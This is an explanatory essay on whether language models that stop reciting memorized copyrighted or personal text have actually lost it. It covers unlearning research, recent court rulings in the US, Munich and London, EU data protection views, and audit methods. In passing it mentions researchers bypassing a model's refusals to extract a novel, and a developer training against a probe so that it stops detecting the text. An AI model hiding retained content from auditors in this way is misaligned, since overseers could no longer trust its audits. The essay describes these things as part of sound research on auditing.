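The curvature edit reduced recitation in general, including of unseen quotations, while BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed the texts it had trained on. The curvature edit didn't need a list of what to forget, though the researchers did use some memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. If near-copies count, with up to a quarter of the tokens different, the edited model recited 8.8 percent of the training passages and 23.8 percent of the quotations. The quotations were also fairly easy to match, since only eight tokens had to agree.

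After the edit, performance on logical reasoning and on questions with the answer in the prompt stayed near its original level. Performance on questions that rely on stored facts fell to between 74 and 86 percent of the original level, and arithmetic fell to between 66 and 74 percent. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Huang and colleagues had expected removing memorized text to reduce general ability. Here, the edit mainly damaged abilities that also need precise recall.

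This edit reduces recitation in general, so a developer couldn't use it to delete one author's novel and keep the Gettysburg Address. It is also unclear how much text the edit removes. Merullo and colleagues measured only the model's single most likely continuation, so the model could fail to recite a passage and still assign it a probability far above chance. To test robustness, they shifted the position of the prompt within the passage, as Huang and colleagues had done, and both their edit and BalancedSubnet were much less sensitive to this than older methods. Shifting prompts is a milder check than the rounding and retraining that undid the other methods. An edit that sets whole components to zero might withstand both, or the remaining 16 percent of quotations might mean that enough of the text survives elsewhere in the network for fine-tuning to rebuild the rest.

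## How courts and regulators treat text that is stored but blocked

A reliable filter works as well as deletion if the law covers only the text that readers receive, but not if it also covers what the model's weights contain. Courts in California, Munich and London have treated this distinction differently since 2025, and a federal judge in New York has yet to rule in a large group of cases against OpenAI.

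Copyright gives an owner control over copying. In the United States a copier can claim fair use, which judges decide by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. A developer might copy a book when it collects training data, when training leaves the text in the weights, and when the model outputs the text. Blocking the output affects only the last of these.

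### The developers' case

In 2023 OpenAI and Google told the US Copyright Office that their models hold no copies of the training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the office that research showed extremely small rates of memorization, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining regurgitation*. The office did not accept these claims outright, and in a May 2025 report it cited Cooper and Grimmelmann for the point that a model's learned patterns range from very abstract to very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the memorized text itself.

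In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed against a group of authors, OpenAI still maintains that a model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining". But it now also accepts that a model may encode a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data, and may continue that passage word for word when prompted. OpenAI calls this highly atypical.

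The company describes four measures against copying:

1. It removes duplicates from the training data. It began this with GPT-2 in 2019 and extended it to near-duplicates for GPT-3.
2. It adjusts training so that the model doesn't return to an excerpt before it has gone through the rest of the data, and relies less on the quirks of single examples.
3. It trains the finished model to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted text.
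4. It screens outputs with a Bloom filter, the same data structure as in MemFree. The filter holds a subset of the training text, which OpenAI chose by testing which sequences were likeliest to come out.

Removing duplicates from the training data and adjusting the training process limit how much text a model memorizes. Refusal training and the output filter deal with text that it has memorized anyway. OpenAI's evidence that the refusal training worked comes from internal evaluations, which measure how well the model refuses but not what is left in the weights.

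OpenAI's best argument that stored but blocked text doesn't matter relies on a 2015 ruling, in which a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of books for its search tool because searchers saw only snippets. OpenAI argues that, under this ruling, what counts is how much text the public can get as a substitute for the original. A model that had memorized a whole novel would then be in the same position as Google's database, which Cooper and Grimmelmann use as their example of text that is present but hidden.

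One weakness of the comparison is that Google decided which pages to withhold and could list them, while a developer doesn't know in advance which passages its refusals will fail to protect.

### What the 0.00012 percent counts

The developers' most quoted number comes from the news publishers' side of the same litigation, in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which has the same title and the same date, 4 September. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies. Dividing 24 by 20 million gives 0.00012 percent. In the same number of conversations he found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim copies from the authors' books. The plaintiffs' own searches gave similar or lower rates:

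| Works | Whose search | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| News articles, all publishers | OpenAI | 0.00012% |
| *New York Times* and *Daily News* group | The publishers | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | The publisher | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | The publisher | 0.000008% |
| *The Intercept* | The publisher | 0.000002% |
| Authors' books | OpenAI | 0.00007% |
| Authors' books | The authors | 0.00003% |

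Both sides therefore agree that copying of these works is very rare in ordinary conversations. This is evidence about what readers receive, and it helps OpenAI's case on market harm.

The rate at which a model reproduces stored text across all conversations is almost no evidence of what its weights contain, because the denominator includes every conversation about recipes or homework. Suppose, with invented figures, that users ask for the text of an article in one conversation in 100,000 and the model supplies it 12 percent of the time. The rate is 0.00012 percent, the same as if users asked in only one conversation in 833,000 and the model always supplied it. A low rate could therefore result from a strong safeguard or from few requests, and neither measures how much the model has memorized.

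Even a low rate of copying can produce many copies across all of OpenAI's stored conversations. Tobitt (2025), in *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers*, reports that the sample was less than 0.05 percent of those conversations, so the full store must exceed 40 billion. At the sample's rate, it would contain at least 48,000 copies from these publishers alone. Most would be short. The two longest that the news filing mentions are 29 and 43 words long.

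The publishers, who had first asked for 120 million conversations, also dispute the sample. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the newspaper sued, replaced about a tenth of those selected for the sample, and applied 19 billion redactions to the rest, which the magistrate judge called unusable. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI calls the demand for the logs an invasion of its users' privacy.

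Some of these complaints have little to do with memorization. The publishers argue that the replacements left out conversations in which ChatGPT looked up live web pages, but text copied from those pages may not be in the model's weights. The redactions could matter more, because if the experts searched the redacted logs, a single blacked-out name would have split a long quotation in two.

A March 2026 order may allow a better comparison. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the magistrate judge told OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it installed its filter against copied text. If the same model copied more before the filter than after, the difference would show how much the filter had been hiding, though users' requests may also have changed.

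Both sides also tried to extract memorized text from the models. OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, collected more than 68,000 outputs and found no copying. With adversarial prompts on 19 articles, he recovered an average of 2.3 percent of the text. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, some on models OpenAI hasn't released. They got partial copies of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and those copies contained, on average, under 4.4 percent of each work's text.

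OpenAI compares that 4.4 percent with the 16 percent of a book that the plaintiffs' experts extracted in the Google case. But Google's design set the limit in that case, while the 4.4 percent only reflects how well the experts' methods worked. After 5.3 million prompts, the authors' expert got 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is 0.62 percent of the book, but the passage is far too long to be a coincidence, so the model had memorized at least that much. The suit also covers GPT-4o, which later reproduced hundreds of words at a time after fine-tuning on Murakami.

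OpenAI repeated the 24-in-20-million count in October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled on fair use by 11 November, when Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reported that Stein had just accepted 56 outside briefs.

### California: stored copies that nobody received

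OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that only two courts had ruled on the use of copyrighted books to train language models. Both courts were in California, and both ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of Claude. Judge William Alsup took for granted their claim that each finished model kept compressed copies of their books. He still ruled for Anthropic on training. The authors had not alleged that any infringing text reached users, and Anthropic ran software between the model and its customers to prevent it. He added that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. (He did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company settled that claim for \$1.5 billion.)

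The judge assumed that the weights stored the copied text, but the developer still won because a safeguard blocked that text from the output. So it didn't matter in this case whether the text had been removed or only suppressed. The ruling gives developers good reason to block copied text but no reason to delete it from the model.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's Llama models would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract the text. He also rejected the claim that the model itself was an infringing adaptation of the books. He stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm, which leaves room for other authors to present a stronger case.

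Llama probably failed to recite the work of Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff, because it never memorized much of it, not because Meta suppressed it. Cooper and colleagues found almost none of his *Sandman Slim* in any model they tested. J. K. Rowling would have had a much stronger case on the same models. Anyone can download Llama, unlike Claude, so a court can't give Meta credit for a filter that users can leave out.

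A third California case is about song lyrics that Claude produced. Atkins (2026) reports in *'I Can't Get An Answer'* that, at a hearing in October 2026, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue.

### Munich: the weights as a copy

German courts have no general fair use defence to apply, so the Munich Regional Court had to decide what the model contained. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known writers. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them word for word when asked simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

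On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA in its case against OpenAI. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court found two separate acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in the output. The court's press release, as summarised in Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), states that fixing a text in the model is already a reproduction. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the tokens of the memorized text often had probabilities close to 100 percent.

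OpenAI relied on a German exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. The court agreed that the exception covers assembling a dataset, but not that it covers memorization, because a model that keeps the lyrics has taken in the work itself rather than only extracting information from it. The law firm CMS notes that the court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs.

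Suppressing the lyrics would not be enough to comply with the Munich ruling against OpenAI. The court ordered the company to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. A filter might satisfy the first requirement, but to satisfy the second, OpenAI would seemingly have to remove the lyrics from the weights or run the models from another country.

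But GEMA could prove its claim because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics so readily. Had OpenAI already blocked them, the court's reasoning would still have applied to the weights, but GEMA would have needed something like fine-tuning to show that the weights contained the lyrics. In practice, a good filter can protect a developer even under a rule that makes the filter legally irrelevant.

In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Jakub Wyczik argues that the court mistook a by-product of training for copying, stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the mining exception. OpenAI didn't set out to store lyrics, which seems relevant to blame, but a text is just as recoverable if the developer stored it by accident. Wyczik's point about the exception is stronger, because developers can't reliably predict which texts a model will memorize, and a rule that permits training only when the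 model memorizes nothing might permit very little training.

The ruling isn't final. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. HÄRTING's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* calls it surprising that the lower court did not refer the question to the European Court of Justice.

### London: weights that never held the pictures

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had trained on millions of pictures, including Getty Images' library. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that it took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

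Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but she rejected Getty's claim against Stability AI because the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI*, 2025). Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty had acknowledged that the weights didn't store the images. Getty argued that making the model had involved copying, and she held that this was not enough.

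The Munich and London decisions reached opposite results, as Lemley and Cooper say, but the two courts may not disagree much about the law. Each asked whether the work was in the model, and they had different models and different evidence before them. The summary paragraph quoted in TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* covers a model that "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)". A claimant who could extract a near-exact picture, or a chapter of a novel, would have a good argument that the paragraph doesn't cover their case. The words in brackets also leave room to argue that deleting a work from the weights later would be too late.

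Getty also complained about particular outputs, but dropped that claim after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Getty said it no longer needed an injunction. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* expresses doubt that this was the main reason, since blocking a limited number of prompts is not much of a victory. Getty's appeal on the infringing-copy question went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

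### When a model counts as a copy

Lemley and Cooper write that American courts haven't yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorized, although over a hundred lawsuits about generative AI are pending. Judges have rejected only the broader claim that a model is an adaptation of everything in its training data.

Cooper and Grimmelmann think the US copyright statute answers whether storing a work in a model makes a copy even when the output is blocked. The statute defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a fixed form, from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. A drive containing the weights of a model that has memorized *1984* seems to fit this definition. On this view, suppressing the text doesn't affect whether a copy exists, although it may still matter for fair use.

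Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will be more practical and find a copy only where it is "straightforward to extract" the work. Cooper co-wrote both papers, but this one is a forecast, and its two writers call the likely result unsatisfying as policy. They disclose that Lemley used to represent the defendants in both California book cases.

The book experiments show how hard this test would be to apply. Gemini 2.5 Pro continued the first *Harry Potter* novel on request, so it would probably count as a copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only after researchers had bypassed its refusals, so lawyers could dispute whether it counts. GPT-4.1 stopped after one chapter and would probably not count, even if the rest of the book is in its weights. A developer could then stop its model from counting as a copy by improving the refusals, and a customer could reverse that by fine-tuning the model.

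Liu and colleagues make the narrower legal argument that courts have found for developers on the condition that safeguards adequately prevent copying, and that their own fine-tuning results undermine that condition. This is a serious challenge to the reasoning in *Bartz*, where the judge relied on the fact that the authors had not complained about outputs. Unless companies start to publish what such fine-tuned models write, it is less of a problem for OpenAI's reading of the Google case, in which text extracted through extreme effort is weak evidence of lost sales.

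### Personal data in the weights

European data protection law raises the same problem for names, addresses and phone numbers. It doesn't apply to anonymous information, so if a model is anonymous, nobody can use that law to demand that its developer correct or erase anything in the weights.

In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It said the weights hold fragments of words and the relations between them, none of which refer to a particular person. It acknowledged that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but thought such attacks generally take disproportionate effort. A person's data rights would therefore apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and a company could answer a complaint by blocking the output.

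The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It held that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from the training set, or obtain it through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used.

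The evidence fits the board's approach better, since Nasr and colleagues extracted people's contact details from ChatGPT very cheaply, but finding a chosen person's phone number would be much harder. A draft Council of Europe report on chatbots and privacy, which Rijo expected member states to adopt in November 2026, cites research on the same kind of attack.

Under the board's test, regulators may still consider who can access a model, so the same weights could pass while they stay inside a company and fail once the company publishes them. Refusals or filters can therefore help a hosted chatbot pass, provided they withstand realistic attacks.

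Suppose someone asks a company to erase a phone number that its model has memorized. Under the Hamburg paper, blocking the number is enough. If the model isn't anonymous under the board's test, the company still holds the number after blocking it and may have to change the weights. The regulator would then need a way to check that the change had worked.

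## What test would show that a text is gone from the weights

A developer who claims to have removed a text is claiming that the model is now no better at producing it than a reference model. This has to be true for every prompt, and it has to stay true after modest further training, because rounding the weights and fine-tuning have brought back text that prompts alone did not.

### The likelihood gap

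Counting copies in the output is a crude way to compare two models, since most of the differences that matter are too small to see in any affordable number of outputs. Probabilities give a finer comparison. Let $x$ be the passage, $p$ a prompt, $M$ the model under test and $R$ the reference model. The gap

$$G(x \mid p) = \log_{10} P_M(x \mid p) - \log_{10} P_R(x \mid p)$$

is the number of powers of ten by which $M$ is likelier than $R$ to write the passage. The subtraction matters because some text is easy to predict for any model. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, point out that a decent model of English should find "Mary had a little lamb" likelier than "correct horse battery staple", whichever of the two it trained on.

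The hypothetical base model that recites a 50-token passage about one time in three has a gap of 25.7. If the model refuses 999 requests in 1,000, the gap falls only to 22.7.

With $T$ for any further training within a fixed budget, which both models receive, the standard for removal is

$$\max_{p,\,T}\;\bigl[\log_{10} P_{T(M)}(x \mid p) - \log_{10} P_{T(R)}(x \mid p)\bigr] \le \epsilon.$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for the gap between two reference models that start from different random weights. The formula can't serve as a test by itself because nobody can try every prompt and every kind of training. One large gap disproves removal, but small gaps only support it, no matter how many are found.

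The privacy score in the MUSE unlearning benchmark also allows for a large negative gap, the sign of a model that its developer has trained to avoid the text. Its formula, as *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* gives it, is

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

AUC is the chance that a detector of training text ranks a random passage from the forget set above a random passage that neither model saw. A score of zero means that the unlearned model's AUC matches the retrained model's, and a large positive or negative score means that it doesn't.

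### Estimating the gap without a second full model

Nobody is going to train a commercial model twice to check on one novel. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained many small models instead. They define the counterfactual memorization of a document $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\bigl[M(A(S), x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\bigl[M(A(S), x)\bigr].$$

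Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and $M$ is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to test every document in the dataset.

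A recipe for pork and noodle soup scored 0.58, meaning models trained on it correctly predicted 58 percentage points more of its tokens than models that were not. An automatically written article about stock options scored 0.04, because the models not trained on it had learned the same wording from near-copies elsewhere in the data.

That low score shows a limit of the method for copyright cases. Deleting one copy of a widely quoted passage hardly changes the model, so the passage counts as barely memorized even if every model can recite it. A reference model for a famous novel has to be trained without any copy of the text, including the quotations in reviews. The scores also come from small models trained for 60 passes over their data, and they don't measure memorization in any particular chatbot. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026)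 still starts from the same definition.

As a substitute that takes fewer resources, a developer can plant a canary, which is a made-up secret, in the training data. Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model on it. When they typed the sentence up to "078-", the model completed the number.

They score a canary by comparing it with the secrets they could have planted but didn't. In another run, they planted "The random number is 281265017". The model found it about 15 times likelier than the runner-up, which differed by one digit. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible secrets, then

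$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2(\text{rank of the planted secret}).$$

A nine-digit canary that ranks first among all nine-digit numbers has an exposure of about 30 bits. The test needs no reference model because the canary was chosen at random. Every number was equally likely to be chosen, so only training can explain why the model ranks the canary first.

Canaries measure how readily a training process memorizes strings of a certain kind, but the result depends heavily on the setup. In the OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues fine-tuned models to rewrite emails and planted four-digit codes in the data as canaries. Codes that appeared only twice had clearly higher exposure than the baseline when other codes appeared up to 64 times, but their exposure fell to the baseline when every code appeared twice.

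When the model could see the code in the email it was rewriting, it learned to copy the code and later failed to recall it, even after extensive repetition. When the code was missing from the email, a few repetitions could be enough for the model to recall it. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low risk under one protocol is insufficient evidence of low risk under another. An author whose novel was in the training data can't use canaries at all, because the developer has to plant them before training.

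### Completions, samples and scores

Tests on the finished model vary in how much a clean result proves. The most common test is also the weakest. The tester supplies the true preceding text and checks whether the model's greedy continuation matches the original. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this test can miss memorized text. Pythia 12B continued a training passage correctly for 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was only its second choice, so the greedy continuation diverged from the passage. Every later token would have been its first choice if the model had got that one right. With ordinary random sampling, the model produced all 50 tokens 16.2 percent of the time.

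Repeated sampling would have caught that passage. If the chance per request is $q$, the number of requests that gives a chance $c$ of seeing the passage at least once is

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-q)}.$$

At 16.2 percent, 17 requests are enough for a 95 percent chance. A chat model that refuses is much harder to catch. The invented model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 produces its memorized passage with a probability of 0.00036 per request, and the chance that 100 requests all come back clean is

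$$(1 - 0.00036)^{100} \approx 0.96.$$

The same arithmetic shows how much a test can prove when it finds no copy. Setting $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ gives $q \approx 3/n$, so if $n$ samples contain no copy, the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. For 100 samples, that is 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million samples, and showing that it is as low as the reference model's $7 \times 10^{-27}$ would take about $4 \times 10^{26}$. Sampling can therefore show that users are unlikely to see a text, but not that the text is gone. The bound also applies only to the prompt and settings that the tester used.

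Heavy sampling matters most when something is suppressing the text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports on ten continuations for each of about a thousand true passage beginnings. One model, Comma, reproduced the next 50 tokens at least once for 3.1 percent of the passages, and when it reproduced a passage, it did so in about seven of the ten continuations. Ten samples are enough to find most such passages, but they would almost always miss them if refusals cut the rate a thousandfold.

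More samples also produce more lucky guesses. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score a model by the most revealing of $k$ samples, on average:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Bigr],$$

where $S_j$ measures how well sample $j$ matches the true answer. They asked models that had unlearned a BBC article for the number of the bus route replacing route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The greedy answers were irrelevant, but the worst of 64 samples gave the right number, 669. So did the worst of 64 from the retrained model, which had never seen the article. A number one digit away from 666 is easy to guess, and only the difference between the two models' scores is evidence of memorization.

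A tester who has the weights can calculate a passage's probability without sampling, whether it is 0.5 or $10^{-27}$. As Cooper and colleagues explain, this takes only one run of the model over the prompt and the passage together. This is a much stronger test, and it measures the likelihood gap directly if a reference model exists. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) uses such scores alongside greedy output because a model might recite less due to a change in how it writes rather than the loss of the text from its weights.

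Scoring can still miss text that the model would produce only from a different prompt. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tests one such prompt change by scoring 50,000 random web passages from the Pile with and without another document before the true beginning. Scoring also cannot find text that an unlearning method has made less likely for the prompts in the test.

Testing the base model avoids refusals. If it assigns a passage no higher probability than a reference model does, pretraining probably never stored the passage. For a claim of removal, the base model is mainly useful for identifying passages worth testing in the chat model.

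### Tests that change the weights

Rounding the weights is a test that takes little compute and can't itself add the text to the model. But if the text doesn't reappear, that is only weak evidence that it's gone, because a developer can sometimes pass the test just by making larger updates to the weights.

Fine-tuning searches the weights much more thoroughly, but enough of it can teach a model any text. A reference model would recite *Coraline* after enough training on *Coraline*. The first safeguard is to keep the tested text out of the fine-tuning data. A 50-token passage with a probability of $7 \times 10^{-27}$ is as hard to guess as 87 coin tosses in a row, and examples that don't contain the passage can't supply that much information about it.

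This answer works less well for short strings. A four-digit code is worth only 13 coin tosses, and a work email address in the company's usual form may be worth fewer, so the fine-tuning data could supply a good part of it. The same applies to loose scores that count common phrases. A fine-tuning test therefore needs controls:

1. The tester gives the same fine-tuning to a reference model. Whatever the fine-tuning itself teaches will raise both models' scores.
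2. If there is no reference model, the tester scores a similar book that came out after training ended, preferably by the same author.
3. The tester repeats the experiment with unrelated training texts of several kinds, including some that the model has never seen and some that it probably memorized. Copying that appears with only one of them might come from that set.

The second control gives a baseline to subtract. Suppose, with invented figures, that fine-tuning raises a model's coverage of an old novel from 10 to 60 percent and of a new one from 8 to 30 percent. The new novel's 22-point rise does not come from memorization, so only the other 28 points of the old novel's 50-point rise are evidence that its text was in the weights.

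The third control guards against wrongly concluding either that a text is still in the weights or that it is gone. The second mistake is possible because fine-tuning only on machine-written stories brought back almost none of *The Handmaid's Tale*.

Relearning speed is the most demanding test, and it makes the objection measurable. The tester trains both models on the text. Both will eventually learn it, but a model that still has a trace of the text will need fewer steps, as the bilingual model did with Korean. This also gives "modest" further training a natural limit, which is the point where the reference model has learned the text too.

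This test can miss memorized text if the unlearning method makes the model slow to learn anything, so the tester should also measure how quickly both models learn new text that neither has seen.

### Looking at internal states

An auditor with the weights can also look for a text in the model's internal states without having the model write anything. Rupa and Andy (2026, *Probe-Geometry Alignment*) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the internal states for memorized texts from those for paraphrases that the model hadn't memorized. For example, the MIT software licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and the paraphrase they used as a control begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". They tested the probe on a text that it hadn't trained on, so that it couldn't succeed just by recognising particular words.

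Some of the probe's success could come from ordinary differences in wording. To estimate how much, Rupa and Andy measured how well a probe could separate two sets of paraphrases, neither memorized, and subtracted that accuracy from the original probe's. The remaining difference averaged 0.35 across the layers of Pythia 70M and 0.30 for Mistral 7B. On Pythia 70M, four published unlearning methods changed the output a great deal but left the signal in place.

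The signal is hard to interpret. An untrained Pythia 70M with random weights still scored 0.19, more than half of the trained model's 0.32 in the same experiment. The signal was strongest in the first layer of the random model but in the middle of the trained one, so the two signals aren't the same. When Rupa and Andy edited one layer's internal states to remove the direction that the probe reads, the model still recited the text almost as well as before. The probe seems to detect that a text is familiar, which doesn't show that anyone could get the text back.

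Low probe accuracy can also be misleading. Rupa and Andy trained models to hide the signal, but in some cases the training reversed it, so the probe got nearly every label wrong. An auditor who reported only accuracy would have concluded that the deletion succeeded, even though a classifier that is always wrong separates the two groups as well as one that is always right. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. A more serious problem is that a developer who trains against a particular probe can no longer use it as independent evidence.

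### Who can run the tests

Meta's Llama models let anyone with enough computing power run most of these tests. For a closed model such as GPT-4o, the developer can run all of them and outsiders very few:

| Test | What the tester needs | Who can run it on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy completion, repeated sampling | The text, and a prompt that gets the model to continue it | Any user, as far as refusals and filters allow |
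| Probability scores, including near-copies | Token probabilities for a chosen text | The developer |
| Base model | The base model's weights | The developer |
| Rounding, internal states | The weights | The developer |
| Fine-tuning, with a new book as control | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Customers of such a service |
| Fine-tuning or relearning against a reference model | The weights, the training data and the money to train again | The developer |
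| Canaries | Control of the training data before training starts | The developer |

Outsiders can therefore disprove a claim that a text has been removed but can hardly support one. Customers' access is also shrinking because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service.

A developer could make its own claims much easier to check by keeping a random sample of books out of pretraining, then comparing their scores with those of similar books it had included. This would apply the logic of canaries to real books without a second training run.

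### What gives a guarantee

The tests so far only provide evidence that a text is gone from the weights. Only two methods guarantee it, and both apply during training. One is to train without the text, which makes the model its own reference model. The developer must first find every copy, which is hard. Exact searches by Liu and colleagues missed many passages because of differences in punctuation and capitalization.

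The other is differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can change the model. The developer caps each example's influence on every update and adds random noise. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

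In effect, $D'$ is the reference model's dataset, and the inequality covers every prompt and every kind of further training that doesn't use the text again. Carlini and colleagues found in 2018 that only differentially private training eliminated memorization of their canaries, and that it reduced accuracy somewhat.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy from the start, with $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. The chance that the model recites a passage from one such sequence is at most 7.4 times (about $e^2$) the chance for a model trained without that sequence, plus $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. For a passage that nobody could guess, the second model's chance is close to zero, so the limit is about one in nine billion per request.

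The guarantee weakens quickly when text repeats, because the team counts each copy as a separate unit, and its data could include the same document up to seven times. By the standard rule for groups of units, seven copies raise the bound to about one in 50,000. From 13 copies, the bound exceeds 1 and carries no information. These are worst-case figures, and the real risk is probably much lower. Still, the guarantee is strongest for a private email that appears once and weakest for a famous novel with extracts all over the web, the kind of text that models recite most.

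Training with differential privacy makes a model considerably less capable. *VaultGemma* reports a score of 51.8 on a test of easy science questions, against 71.3 for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size, and 11.2 against 39.8 on a trivia test. Some of the difference may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. The paper compares its model's usefulness with that of non-private models from about five years earlier. It also warns developers against applying differential privacy only when they fine-tune, since this does nothing about text that pretraining has already stored.

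### What developers disclose

The team also tested its model for memorization. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared the next 50 tokens the model produced with the original text. It found no exact copies and no copies within a 10 percent edit distance, whereas every ordinary Gemma model produced copies at a detectable rate.

By the rule of three, no hits in a million passages means that the model reproduces fewer than about three in a million under this test. The training data had 13 trillion tokens, enough for 130 billion passages of that length, so the result is still consistent with up to roughly 390,000 memorized passages. The formal guarantee makes such memorization unlikely for text that appears only once in the training data. Without that guarantee, the same clean test would show much less.

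*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), also from Google, reports the same kind of test on models trained without differential privacy. Approximate copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones, so counting only exact copies would have missed nearly all the copying. The developers found no personal data in the outputs. Both reports prompt the model with the true beginning of a text and check whether it completes the rest. When this kind of test finds no copying, it gives weaker evidence that the text is gone than any other kind.

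Other developers' reports have had the same weakness. Hayes and colleagues warned in 2024 that the extraction rates in reports on models such as Gemini and Llama, which were measured with greedy continuations, could differ substantially from what users could extract. None of the reports they list as giving extraction rates is from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The situation in 2026 is much the same. OpenAI's court filing of September 2026 cites internal evaluations of how well its models refuse. In October, Schwarzschild and colleagues advised auditors to test under three conditions, with the secret visible, hidden, or replaced by another, and to report exposure as well as exact recovery. They cite the reports on PaLM 2, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 as examples of developers publishing memorization tests. All three reports are from Google and date from 2024 or earlier.
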